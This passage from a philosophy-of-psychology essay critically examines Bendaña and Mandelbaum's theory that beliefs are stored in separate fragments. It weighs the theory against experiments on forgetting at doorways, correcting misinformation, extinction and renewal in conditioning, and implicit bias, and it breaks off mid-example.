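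*Visual event boundaries trigger forgetting despite active maintenance in visual working memory* (Ongchoco and Xu, 2024) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the theory. A hundred people watched an animated walk through a museum, stopping to memorise five images and then, 12 seconds later, to identify them. Going through a doorway during the delay had no significant overall effect on memory. It reduced memory for the first image but not for the other four, and a second experiment with three images and another hundred people had the same outcome. If the doorway had closed a fragment containing all the images, memory for all of them should have been worse.

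### The two-list experiment

Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2008) as evidence for the Environmental Principle. People memorised 20 everyday objects, such as a tennis ball and a stapler, in a distinctive setting that included a blue basket. In a later session they learned a second set, laid out on a table. Before learning it, one group returned to the original room and described what they had done in the first session. The other group got no reminder and learned the second set in a different room with a different experimenter. In a third session, everyone tried to recall the objects.

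People in the reminder group included many objects from the second set when they tried to recall the first, but didn't include objects from the first set when they tried to recall the second. The other group mixed up the sets less often, and about equally in both directions. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, report that several later studies found the same pattern, though they also cite an exception. They add that being in the same room has worked consistently as a reminder, but other reminders have not. This supports the idea that fragments have places as headings.

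Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain the result by proposing that the first session opens a new fragment for the first set of objects. The reminder reopens that fragment, so objects from the second set go into it too, and people later recall both sets when they try to recall the first. Without a reminder, the new room opens a new fragment, and the sets are stored separately.

This explains why the reminder group mixed objects from the second set into the first, but not why they didn't make the reverse mistake. If they had stored both sets in one fragment, trying to recall the second set should retrieve that fragment and bring back objects from the first as well. To explain the asymmetry, Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have to say that the second set also went into a fragment of its own. They could say that the table was different enough from the basket for a new fragment to form. But then a new fragment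 can form in a familiar room, and it is no longer clear what the Environmental Principle predicts.

Some other explanations need no fragments. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* considers one that would work with a single store, based on how distinct the two learning sessions are in time.

Kiley and Parks tested whether the room is what matters. They had 64 students learn two lists of words on consecutive days and recall both on the third day, always in the same room with the same experimenter. Before learning the second list, half of the students wrote about one of the saddest events in their lives, while the other half read about geography. Before the recall test, half of each group did the writing task and the other half did the reading task, which made four groups of 16.

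Only the students who read about geography on both days showed the one-way pattern. They included an average of 3.9 words from the second list when recalling the first, and 2.4 words from the first when recalling the second. In the other three groups, mistakes were no more common in one direction than the other. If the room determined which fragment opens, all four groups should have shown the pattern. A second experiment also found the pattern only when people's mood was the same on all three days.

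If headings include moods as well as places, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum could suggest, then students whose mood had changed should have had trouble finding the right fragment and recalled fewer correct words. Kiley and Parks found no reliable effect of mood on the number of correct words, though with only 16 students per group they could easily have missed a small one. Still, the experiment shows that returning to the same room isn't enough to produce the one-way pattern.

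### How many places are there?

Many of these difficulties arise because the principles don't define a new environment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that a first visit to Spain opens a fragment for Spain, and that Madrid Airport and the Sagrada Familia each get their own. They expect the Spain fragment to contain less than the fragments for particular cities, because the more specific place takes precedence. They compare this to people knowing more about birds than about animals in general, although every bird is an animal.

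The comparison suggests a preferred level of detail between the very general and the very specific. But if the more specific place always takes precedence, a room should take precedence over a city. The explanation of the doorway effect also requires a new fragment for every new room, so a tourist who visits a museum with 40 rooms would leave with 40 fragments. If a guide in one of those rooms had mentioned that people in Madrid eat dinner late, the tourist might not think of it at the hotel that evening.

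Someone who does nearly all their reading at one desk has the opposite problem. Unless they copy what they learn under other headings, their knowledge of medieval history, tax law and gardening will all be in the desk fragment. Being at the desk would then not separate these subjects, and contradictions between them would trigger revision because they would be in the same fragment.

A fragment for a new place presumably starts out almost empty. You can still order coffee in a café you have never visited, so you must be using beliefs from somewhere else. Aronowitz describes someone who knows in a biological context that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but takes them for a vegetable on seeing them on a restaurant menu. This person would probably make the same mistake in a restaurant they had never been to. The mistaken belief can't have come from the fragment for that restaurant,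 so there must be a fragment for restaurants in general or for menus. If people rely on such general fragments whenever they go somewhere new, particular places matter less than the Environmental Principle suggests.

It is also unclear how the passage of time affects which fragment is found. To explain why extinguished conditioned responses come back, Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the passage of time as a change of context, much like a change of room. But Bar Bert is still the same café a month later. If a new fragment can be opened because a month has passed, the concept of the café isn't enough to determine which fragment a regular will find there.

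Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite no experiments on the fallbacks (the Secondary Property, Recency and Size Principles) or on the order in which they apply. Almost every theory of memory predicts that people tend to think of recently used information, so an experimenter would have to set the principles against each other. For example, people could learn many connected facts in one room and then a few in another, and later answer a question in a third place that brings neither room to mind. If the five-step procedure is right, they should try the facts from the second room first. Testing the Size Principle would also require a way to count the links between a person's beliefs, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't provide.

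## What happens when two fragments contradict each other?

Ruth believes at the office that the swimming pool is closed on Mondays, and believes at home that it isn't. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, she could hold both beliefs for years without noticing the conflict, or the conflict could end this evening, depending on which of her fragments are open at the same time.

### Three ways to hold a contradiction

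Suppose first that Ruth had read the old leaflet at the office, so that both beliefs about the pool were in her work fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the mind automatically detects a contradiction inside a fragment. The result is dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict. Ruth can relieve it for a while by thinking about something else she values, by working on the feeling itself, or by getting drunk, but it will return because the contradiction is still there. To end it, she has to erase one of the beliefs, probably the one she identifies with less, or sequester it, which means moving it to another fragment. Sequestering a belief cuts its inferential connections, so it is less likely to become active again.

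In the original story, Ruth read the leaflet at home while her work fragment was closed, so she felt no discomfort and had no motive to revise anything.

Finally, suppose that the colleague who told Ruth about the pool calls her at home on Sunday evening, and the call activates her work fragment while her home fragment is still active. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the two fragments to merge. Under their principle, Merge, when two fragments with inconsistent information are active together, the mind deletes, deactivates or sequesters whatever causes the conflict and combines the rest into one new, consistent fragment. If Ruth trusts her colleague more than an old leaflet, the new fragment will contain the belief that the pool is closed on Mondays. It will also contain a belief that used to be only in her home fragment, that her son has no lesson if the pool is closed. She can then infer that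 he has no lesson on Monday and leave his swimming bag in the cupboard.

In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention an alternative in which two fragments synchronise without merging, keep their contents "as is", and can diverge again later. Taken literally, this would leave the contradiction in place, because neither fragment's contents would change. They may mean that the mind corrects only the conflicting belief and leaves everything else where it was. In that case, Ruth could work out at home that her son has no lesson, but not at the office the next morning, because her work fragment still wouldn't contain the belief that connects the pool with the lesson.

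### Where the losing belief goes

Merge allows the mind to delete a belief, but in another footnote in the chapter, Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that this ever happens for cognitive reasons, such as losing one's evidence. They accept that a person can lose a belief by getting hit on the head with a rock. If their doubt is right, the mind has to handle ordinary contradictions entirely by deactivating and sequestering.

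Deactivating a belief is hard to fit into the theory. Fragments open and close as wholes, so a belief that stayed inactive inside an open fragment would need a separate mechanism to keep it inactive. The merged fragment would also still contain the contradiction, although Merge is supposed to produce a consistent fragment.

That leaves sequestering, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't explain what determines where the belief goes. The destination can't be a fragment that already contains the opposite belief, and it needs a heading so that a search can find it. If Ruth's mind moved the leaflet's claim into a fragment for the pool itself, she might start believing it again whenever she took her son swimming.

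If the mind sequesters an old belief instead of deleting it, a person could return to that belief in the right surroundings without new evidence, whereas a deleted belief would have to be learned again. Because Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that the mind erases beliefs, they should expect some relapses of this kind.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

If contradictory beliefs cause trouble only when both are active, people can act sensibly by keeping them apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the mind does this by following a principle they take from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, "let sleeping dogs lie", which saves effort by doing nothing until something prompts it. A fragment stays closed unless a search targets its heading, and the search ends once it finds that heading. When a neighbour in Ruth's kitchen asks about the pool, the open home fragment supplies an answer, so nothing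 prompts a search for the work fragment. Ruth can plan her Monday around one consistent set of beliefs, even if one of them is false.

But suppose Ruth is in her kitchen and tries to remember the code for the office door. This activates her work fragment, and her home fragment is presumably still active too. Merge, as stated, requires only that two fragments with inconsistent contents are active together, so Ruth doesn't have to be thinking about the pool. Remembering the door code should therefore settle what she believes about the pool's opening hours, and anyone who often thinks about work at home should soon have consistent beliefs across the two fragments. This is awkward for a theory that predicts people hold many contradictory beliefs.

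One solution is to say that fragments close very quickly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum raise this possibility, citing evidence that people can switch between trusting and distrusting mindsets from one trial to the next, with exposures of only 800 milliseconds. But if fragments close that fast, two will seldom be open together, and Merge will seldom happen. A better solution is to require that both conflicting beliefs come to mind before revision happens. However, revision then depends on which individual beliefs are active, and it becomes less clear what the fragments add to the explanation.

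### Would everything merge in the end?

Each merger turns two fragments into one. Someone with 200 fragments who went through 199 mergers and opened no new fragments would end up with the single database of the Web. This doesn't happen because, according to the Environmental Principle, new places open new fragments. Someone who visits 50 new places a year and merges ten pairs of fragments gains 40 fragments. Someone who has lived in the same village for decades and rarely leaves it could be losing fragments. The theory therefore seems to predict that people with settled routines contradict themselves less than travellers do. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't discuss this prediction, and it isn't obviously true.

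If sequestering puts the losing belief in a new fragment of its own, a merger turns two fragments into one large fragment and one tiny one. The number of fragments stays the same, but their sizes become more unequal with each merger. The Size Principle would speed this up, because a search that has failed everywhere else opens the largest fragment. That fragment will therefore often be open alongside others, and will absorb any that contradict it.

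Merging also changes much more than a small contradiction requires. A contradiction about a swimming pool would cause everything Ruth has learned at home to be combined with everything she has learned at work, under a heading that Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't specify. If the new fragment kept only one of her two copies of the belief that she is reliable, Multiple Resistance implies that this belief would become easier to revise. People would then become less sure of themselves each time they resolved a contradiction. Synchronising has neither consequence and fits the rest of the theory better.

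An experiment could test whether contradictory fragments merge or only synchronise. Participants would learn unrelated facts in two rooms, plus a claim in each room that contradicts the claim in the other. The experimenter would then remind half of them of both claims. If the fragments merge, these participants should recall the unrelated facts about equally well in either room. If the fragments only synchronise, the reminder should change what participants believe about the disputed claim but leave the rest of their memory as it was. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite no experiment of this kind.

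### Forgetting what you used to think

The evidence they do offer for Merge, which they call suggestive, comes from research on attitude change. People who have just changed their attitude have trouble recalling the earlier one, even when they stated it recently. If they have to guess, they tend to say it was the same as their present attitude. We would expect this if the mind had removed the old attitude and left one consistent fragment.

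We would also expect this finding, even without fragments, if people don't remember their old attitude and assume that they haven't changed much. Nor does the finding show that there were ever two fragments to merge, since revision inside a single fragment would produce the same mistake. A belief about one's past attitude is also different from the attitude itself. Someone can remember that they used to support a policy without still supporting it, so failing to remember that support is weak evidence about whether the old attitude is still stored.

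### Seeing a false claim next to its correction

Research on correcting misinformation bears more directly on whether contradictory beliefs have to be active together before people revise them. A theory developed by Panayiota Kendeou and her colleagues suggests that corrections should restate the false claim. As described in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025), reading such a correction reactivates the reader's memory of the claim. The old and new information are then active together, which allows the reader to integrate them, and the new information comes to dominate over time. Many psychologists used to advise against repeating a false claim while correcting it, because repetition makes claims seem more familiar and so more believable.

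*Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?*, on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes how Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky tested this. They had 60 undergraduates read pairs of news stories, and in half of the pairs the second story corrected something in the first. Some corrections stated only the new claim, some also implied that it replaced an earlier one, and some also repeated the earlier claim. When the students answered questions about the events, the false claim influenced their answers most if the correction had stated only the new claim, and least if it had repeated the old one.

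Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, measured 52 students' belief in false headlines before and after correction while tracking their eye movements. The students rated headlines for accuracy on a four-point scale, and later saw true headlines that corrected the false ones. Some true headlines appeared alone, some had a label announcing a correction, and some came just after the false headline, now also labeled. Belief in the false headlines fell in all three conditions, but it ended at least 0.27 standard deviations lower when the false headline had reappeared than in the other two. In that condition, the students also looked soonest at the detail that had changed, and their odds of confidently remembering the correction were more than twice as high.

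These results support the idea that people revise more when they have both claims in mind. But part of the benefit may come from extra reading time, because students who saw the false headline again spent longer on the topic. Kendeou and colleagues' own evidence is closer to the process that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe. According to Wellons and Wahlheim, Kendeou's team asked people to think aloud while reading texts that refuted a false idea. Readers' remarks showed that they noticed the conflict when they had both ideas in mind, and they expressed less confusion after reading the refutation's critical sentence.

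These studies are harder to interpret as evidence about fragments. Wellons and Wahlheim's students saw every headline in one session at the same screen. By the Environmental Principle, a false headline and its correction should have gone into the same fragment, where the mind is supposed to resolve contradictions automatically, so a reminder should have made little difference. To explain why it helped, Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have to say that a new fragment opened during the session, perhaps because some minutes had passed. They give a similar explanation for an experiment in which people kept relying on a retracted story about a warehouse fire. But as with the two-list experiment, this kind of explanation makes it hard to tell what the theory rules out.

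In these studies, successful revision also seems to involve keeping a record of the false claim together with the fact that it is false, whereas Merge removes the false claim or cuts its connections. In Wellons and Wahlheim's experiment, belief in a false headline fell by 1.33 standard deviations when students confidently remembered that it had been wrong, and by only 0.43 when they didn't. Wahlheim and colleagues retested 351 people after a week and 369 after a month. In the one-week experiment, belief in the false headlines rose again to the extent that people had forgotten the corrections.

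Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that "the headline about Virginia was wrong" is a new belief, consistent with the correction, and that the mind has still got rid of the old one. But then the old belief shouldn't return just because the new one fades. Its return makes sense if the mind had only sequestered it, or if another copy had survived elsewhere. It also makes sense if the false claim had stayed in a single memory and still felt familiar after people forgot the correction.

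Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, studied beliefs that people already held. They asked 500 American adults sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. In that order, 20.5 per cent of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the reverse order, which brought the relevant facts to mind first. Participants then saw their three answers together and could change them. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to do so, and in a second experiment with 274 people, 97 per cent of the changes they made to sets like this one were towards consistency. Some of these changes may not have been changes of belief, since 56 per cent of the inconsistent participants attributed the inconsistency to how they had interpreted the question.

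Sommer and Lombrozo argue that fragments aren't needed to explain any of this. If fragments are organised by topic, all three beliefs about whales and mammals should be in the same one, and the mind should already have made them consistent. If fragments are so small that each contains a single statement, they explain nothing. However, Bendaña and Mandelbaum organise fragments mainly by place, and people may have learned these facts in different places. The three beliefs also contain no explicit contradiction until someone infers that whales have hair. A fragment with 1,000 beliefs contains about 166 million sets of three, and no mind could check them all, so even a single fragment could hold all three beliefs for years. But anyone who gives this reply accepts Sommer and Lombrozo's main point, that people can stay inconsistent simply because they have never had the relevant beliefs in mind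 together.

### Augustine's picture of God

Some conflicts continue even when the person is aware of them. Aronowitz gives the example of Augustine, who describes in his *Confessions* how he came to believe that God is immaterial but couldn't stop picturing God as something spread out through space. He tried to drive these images out "by this single blow", but they came back almost immediately. If Augustine's two ways of thinking of God were in separate fragments, both fragments were open and he could feel the conflict between them. Merge predicts that he would have ended up with a single consistent view.

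Aronowitz suggests that the conflict may have lasted because one side was visual and the other abstract. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could develop this by denying that the image was a belief. Someone who has measured the two equal lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer but doesn't believe it is. An image of God filling space also isn't the negation of the sentence "God is immaterial", so there may have been no contradiction of the kind Merge removes.

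This reply is less convincing because Augustine says he felt forced to think of God in this way, and the images seem to have affected his reasoning about God. Another possibility is that he did get rid of the belief each time, but each new image restored it. Mandelbaum has argued elsewhere that people automatically accept what they perceive and have to make an effort to reject it. If the same is true of vivid mental images, Augustine would have had to keep rejecting his, and the belief would have returned whenever his attention slipped. That explains well why he describes repeated struggles with the images, but it also means that merging two fragments may not resolve a contradiction for long.

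Aronowitz also points out that Augustine describes his divided mind as a kind of war. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, the discomfort of a contradiction motivates people to remove it. Augustine felt plenty of discomfort and was strongly motivated to end the conflict, but it continued.

### Protecting cherished beliefs

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say little in their chapter about conflicts that people notice but don't resolve, but *Belief*, Mandelbaum's later work with Nicolas Porot, suggests an explanation. Porot and Mandelbaum propose that people have at least two mechanisms for updating beliefs. One adjusts most beliefs to the evidence, and lets people easily accept that the Nile is longer than the Amazon. The other, the psychological immune system, protects beliefs that are central to how people see themselves. When evidence threatens one of these beliefs, people tend to reject the evidence,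 but sometimes they accept it as valid and yet come to hold the belief more strongly.

As evidence, Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study of 86 countries, which found that partisanship was on average six percentage points higher just before an election than at quieter times. They think partisanship should fall at that point if people simply followed the evidence, because voters then have the most information about both sides. But campaigns also push people to take sides, and Porot and Mandelbaum accept that more than one factor is probably involved.

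Mandelbaum and Porot, in *How the Cognitive Science of Belief Can Transform the Study of Mental Health*, apply both fragmentation and the psychological immune system to Cotard's syndrome, in which patients believe they are dead but may still eat dinner. Mandelbaum and Porot suggest that the patient noticed that being alive no longer felt the way it used to, and inferred that they had died. The knowledge that dead people don't get hungry may be stored in another fragment, so the patient can feel hungry without noticing the contradiction.

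Suppose the patient does notice that their rumbling stomach contradicts their belief that they are dead. They have been telling people that they are dead, and people have responded with blank stares and accusations of irrationality. Admitting the mistake would mean giving up the belief that they are rational, which Mandelbaum and Porot think would be crushing. So the patient concludes that dead people's stomachs sometimes rumble.

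The patient in this account resolves the contradiction by giving up the belief that the dead don't get hungry. The immune system explains why the delusion survives, which fits Merge well enough if the "weaker" belief is the one that matters less to the person. But the immune system doesn't explain how someone can keep holding two beliefs that they know conflict. Augustine's case is even harder to explain, because he was trying to get rid of the image of God in space, and it is hard to see why a system that protects cherished beliefs would protect that one.

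The account may also fail for many patients with Cotard's syndrome, which often accompanies severe depression. Mandelbaum and Porot write that clinically depressed people tend not to believe that they are good, smart and rational. A patient with no such belief to protect should find it easier to accept evidence that they are alive.

Their advice on treatment would provide a test of why the delusion survives. They recommend that clinicians strengthen a patient's sense of self, for instance by having the patient reflect on their values, before drawing attention to evidence against the delusion. If the delusion survives because the relevant knowledge is in a closed fragment, reminding the patient that the dead don't get hungry should be enough to weaken it. If it survives because admitting the mistake would be too painful, the reminder should work only or mainly after the clinician has strengthened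 the patient's sense of self.

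## Is the same belief stored in several copies?

When people believe a false claim again after a correction, a second copy of the belief may have survived in another fragment. Redundancy is the claim that the mind stores such copies, and Multiple Resistance is the claim that the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to revise. Much of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence for copies comes from experiments in which animals or people learn a simple association, appear to lose it, and then show it again in another setting.

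### Learning that comes back

If a bell often rings just before a dog gets food, the dog starts to salivate at the bell. Psychologists call this conditioning. If the bell then keeps ringing without any food, the dog gradually stops salivating, which they call extinction.

The effect of extinction depends on where the dog is, even though extinction looks like unlearning. If the dog learned about the bell in room A and went through extinction in room B, it salivates at the bell again when it returns to room A, although nobody has paired the bell with food since. This is called renewal, and this form of it is called ABA renewal, after the order of the rooms. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a study of rats by Rauhut and colleagues (2001) to show that renewal can occur after as many as 160 extinction trials. Researchers have also found renewal in humans and pigeons, according to *Extinction context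 is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*.

An extinguished response can also return in the same room after enough time, an effect called spontaneous recovery. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, describe an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a signal, went through extinction and then spent up to 14 days in their home cages. The longer they had been away, the more fear they showed.

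In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanation, the dog stores the link between bell and food in a fragment for room A. That fragment stays closed during extinction in room B, so nothing changes it, and it opens again when the dog returns to room A. They explain spontaneous recovery similarly, by treating a later time as a new context.

This leaves out the start of extinction. The dog salivates the first few times it hears the bell in room B, or there would be nothing to extinguish, so it must already have access to the link between bell and food there. If that link comes from the fragment for room A, then that fragment is open during extinction and should change. So the explanation requires a second copy, which the dog uses in room B and extinction removes. This makes renewal evidence for Redundancy, not just for separate stores. But it is unclear how the copy gets into the fragment for room B.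 Bendaña and Mandelbaum's copying rule puts important information into a fragment with its own heading, such as "warbler", not into the fragment for every place where it might be useful.

They also suggest thinking of the association as a relation between the bell, the food and a context. But that makes copies less necessary. If a dog learns that the bell means food in room A but not in room B, it has learned two different facts, not two copies of one, and it could keep both in one store without contradiction.

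### One association and a safety signal

The psychologist Mark Bouton has long defended a different explanation. In *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, Bouton, Maren and McNally conclude that extinction does little to erase the original learning. The animal learns to inhibit the response, and it inhibits it mainly in the context where extinction took place.

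Paskewitz and colleagues show how this could work with a single stored association, using a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard mathematical model of conditioning. Each cue, including the room, has a weight, which is positive if the cue signals a shock and negative if it signals safety. The animal's expectation of a shock is the sum of the weights of the cues present, or zero if the sum is negative. After each trial, the weight of every cue that was present changes as follows:

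change in weight = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected)

"What happened" is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. Suppose a rat has learned in room A that a tone signals a shock, so that the tone has a weight of 1, while room B has a weight of 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, extinction in room B goes like this:

| Extinction trials so far | Weight of the tone | Weight of room B | Expectation of a shock |
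|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Once the two weights cancel out, the rat no longer expects a shock. The absence of a shock then doesn't surprise it, so another 160 trials would teach it nothing more. But outside room B, the safety signal is gone, and the tone frightens the rat again.

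To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues assume that negative weights fade over time and positive ones don't. An experiment by Hendersen provides some independent evidence for this. Animals learned that one cue signalled a shock and another signalled safety. After 35 days they feared the first cue as much as other animals did after one day, but the safety signal calmed them less.

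The basic model doesn't explain the result of another experiment, in which animals went through extinction with two cues, each in its own room, and showed more fear when the experimenters then swapped the rooms. Under that model, both rooms should have become safety signals, so swapping them should have made no difference. Paskewitz and colleagues deal with this by giving each combination of cue and room its own weight. When an animal goes through extinction with two cues at different times, its response to the earlier one recovers more, and Paskewitz and colleagues have only a preliminary explanation for this.

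Still, the model undermines an important step in the argument for copies. Bendaña and Mandelbaum write that the Web cannot explain why a change of context would change which information is accessible. In the model, the association between tone and shock stays accessible in every room, but something else counteracts it in room B. This doesn't rule out copies, and Paskewitz and colleagues point out that other models of conditioning store separate records of experiences and retrieve them later. But ABA renewal alone gives us little reason to prefer copies.

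The timing of extinction is also hard for the copy explanation to account for. *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* reports moderate to strong renewal in rats that underwent extinction one to three days after learning, but little or none when extinction came within an hour. A natural interpretation is that early extinction erases the association, although Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that minds erase beliefs for such reasons. They could instead say that the original fragment was still open an hour later and extinction changed it, but their explanation of forgetting at doorways requires a fragment to close as soon as someone walks into another room.

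### A test in a third room

Testing the animal in a third room, C, where it has learned nothing about the tone, would separate the two explanations better. In Bouton's explanation, the response should return in room C because the safety signal from room B is missing. The response may be somewhat weaker than in room A, since a room where an animal has received shocks can itself come to signal shock.

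But Bendaña and Mandelbaum's search principles predict that the fear probably won't return in room C. The fragment for room C contains nothing about the tone. If no heading matches, the Recency Principle reopens the fragment that was open last. For a rat that has come straight from room B, this is the fragment in which the tone is harmless, so the rat shouldn't be afraid. For a rat that has spent the night in its home cage, it is the fragment for the cage, which contains nothing about tones either. The search then moves to the largest fragment, which for a laboratory rat is probably the one for the cage again. The fear would return only if the fragment for room A were the largest. A separate fragment headed "tone" wouldn't bring the fear back, because the tone would have opened it during extinction as well.

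Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020) ran this test with rewards instead of shocks in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning*. Rats learned that one of two sounds signaled a drink of alcohol or sugar water, and the researchers counted how often they went to the drinking port during that sound. The "rooms" were chambers with different floors, walls and smells. After extinction in B, 19 of 23 rats responded more in A than in B. In a separate group tested in C, 15 of 23 responded more than they had at the end of extinction. This ABC effect was three to four times smaller than the ABA effect and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

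That is weak evidence by itself, but Khoo and colleagues also list nine earlier studies that used rewards and tested animals in a third context. All nine found renewal there, though one found it only with sugar, not with alcohol. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports similar results for rats that had learned to avoid something unpleasant. They responded more outside the extinction context than inside it (an average of 4.3 against 3.2), and the difference was no smaller in a third context than in the original one. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* says that experiments can miss renewal because it is hard to design a third context that is really different from the other two.

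So the response does tend to return in a third room. Bouton's explanation predicts this, but the search principles, on the most natural reading, don't. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that the search sometimes finds the fragment for room A and sometimes the one for room B, which would explain why Khoo and colleagues found a weaker effect in C than in A. They could then still claim that the same belief is stored in several copies, but they would have to give up the Recency Principle or add something to it.

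The evidence on AAB renewal is more favorable to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory. In AAB renewal experiments, the animal learns and goes through extinction in the same room, then is tested in another. If both lessons go into one fragment, the mind should remove the contradiction there, leaving no old copy to find in the other room. Khoo and colleagues found no AAB renewal. Only 6 of 23 rats responded more in the new context, and the rats trained with alcohol responded less there. The model that Paskewitz and colleagues use predicts AAB renewal only slightly weaker than the other kinds. But five of the eleven earlier studies of AAB renewal that Khoo and colleagues list did find it, which is hard to explain if the mind had already removed the contradiction.

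### Counting copies

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also use copies to explain why implicit bias is hard to remove. Implicit biases are automatic reactions to social groups, which psychologists measure indirectly, for instance by how fast people sort faces and words. Citing Devine and colleagues (2012) and Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that experimenters can reduce a person's implicit bias, but that it has returned when they retest the person after a brief delay. They suggest that the experimenter changes the copy in the fragment that is open during the session, and that the later test measures a different copy.

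As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone has five copies of a stereotype, each in the fragment for a different setting, and a training session corrects one of them. If they are tested straight afterwards in the same setting, they will use the corrected copy, and the training will appear to have worked. But in a later test, in one of the five settings chosen at random, there is an 80 per cent chance that they will use the old stereotype.

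More sessions would help, but slowly. If each session takes place in a randomly chosen setting, a given copy has a four in five chance of being missed each time. After five sessions, the chance that it has been missed every time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, because some sessions will have repeated earlier settings. With 20 copies, it would take about 22 sessions to bring that chance down to 33 per cent. The idea behind Multiple Resistance is that more copies take more sessions to reach.

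The calculation explains a quick recovery well, but so do some simpler ideas. The effect of the training may have worn off, or people may have gone back to the conversations and news stories that taught them the stereotype. Recovery also doesn't seem inevitable, since Devine and colleagues titled their paper *Long-Term Reduction in Implicit Race Bias*.

To test the copy explanation, researchers could give one group five training sessions in a single room and another group one session in each of five rooms. If the copies are real, the second group should improve much more when tested in all five rooms. The closest evidence comes from experiments on extinction in several contexts. Chao (2024), in *Learning in Multiple Contexts*, reports that most studies have found less renewal after this kind of extinction. But the single-association model predicts this too, because each new room starts with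 a weight of zero. In the example above, the tone's weight therefore falls to 0.5 in the first extinction room, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third.

The two explanations differ on what happens when the animal returns to room A. If the original copy is in the fragment for room A, extinction in three other rooms shouldn't affect it, and the response should return at full strength. In the single-association model, most of the association has gone, so the response should be weaker. In *Extinction in multiple contexts does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable*, Bouton, García Gutiérrez and colleagues (2006) compared rats that went through extinction in three contexts with rats that had the same number of trials in one. They tested for renewal in the original context and in a new one, and found that using three contexts didn't necessarily reduce it. The result in the original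 context is what we would expect if there were copies, but the result in the new context is harder to explain that way, because the search still has to find the old copy from there.

Researchers have also varied the number of contexts in which an association is first learned, which comes closest to a direct test of Multiple Resistance. An association learned in several contexts should have more copies, so more of it should survive extinction. According to Chao, few studies have looked at this, but learning in several contexts seems to lead to a larger recovery. This result, too, can be explained without copies, because varied practice may make the association stronger or make it generalise more readily to new places.

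### Returning and resisting

Even if there are copies, they may not explain why a belief resists revision. Suppose a man moves house after 20 years at the same address. He has used the old address at work, at the bank and at the dentist's, so he presumably has many copies of the belief that he lives there. But he immediately accepts that he lives somewhere else. A few weeks later, he absent-mindedly writes the old address on a form at the dentist's. The old belief is easy to revise in any one setting, even though it can return in another.

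Only the open fragment matters when a belief is revised, and it contains one copy of the belief, however many there are elsewhere. Multiple Resistance should therefore predict that someone could easily be persuaded in a seminar room that they were a bad person, then go home and think as well of themselves as ever. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that people resist the conclusion itself, and that probably no amount of evidence would make them believe it.

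Bendaña and Mandelbaum partly answer this by saying that copies are only part of why some beliefs are strong, and that a belief with more copies is connected to more other beliefs. But those connections are spread over many fragments, most of them closed. The number of copies could make a belief hard to revise in the seminar room only if the closed fragments affected what happens in the open one, and under Locality they normally don't.

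### Why beliefs about oneself should have the most copies

Bendaña and Mandelbaum use the term "core beliefs" for the beliefs that one is good, smart, reliable, consistent and strong. They think that most people have these beliefs, and that a person can hold them unconsciously and alongside their opposites. They argue that core beliefs have the most copies because they are active whatever a person is thinking about. Someone choosing a restaurant, buying a fridge or getting married, for example, will take the outcome as evidence about what sort of person they are. In a fragmented mind, a belief can be available in every context only if every fragment has a copy, or if the architecture makes it available in some other way. If there is no other way, core beliefs must have as many copies as there are fragments.

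Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite research on cognitive dissonance to support their claim that core beliefs are active everywhere. Many standard cases of dissonance don't seem to involve a contradiction. For example, someone can smoke and believe that smoking is bad for them without being illogical. Some psychologists have concluded that dissonance has other causes, but this makes it hard to say when dissonance should occur, and any change of attitude could count as an example. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the contradiction involves a core belief. The smoker believes that they are smart and that a smart person wouldn't smoke, which conflicts with the fact that they smoke.

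This makes the theory more precise, but perhaps not precise enough. A psychologist who can choose from five core beliefs and add a premise such as "a smart person wouldn't smoke" could find a contradiction behind almost any decision.

### Joining the Marines

Their main example is effort justification, the finding that people like something more when they have suffered or worked hard for it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, in which people who had to embarrass themselves to join a group liked it more than people who didn't. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) found that people liked a group more after stronger electric shocks, but only if the shocks were a condition of joining. If the group had merely become linked with pain in people's minds, they should have liked it less. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people are making an inference, though not consciously.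 They imagine a woman who goes through a long and painful initiation into the Marines, and reconstruct her reasoning roughly like this:

1. I worked very hard to join the Marines.
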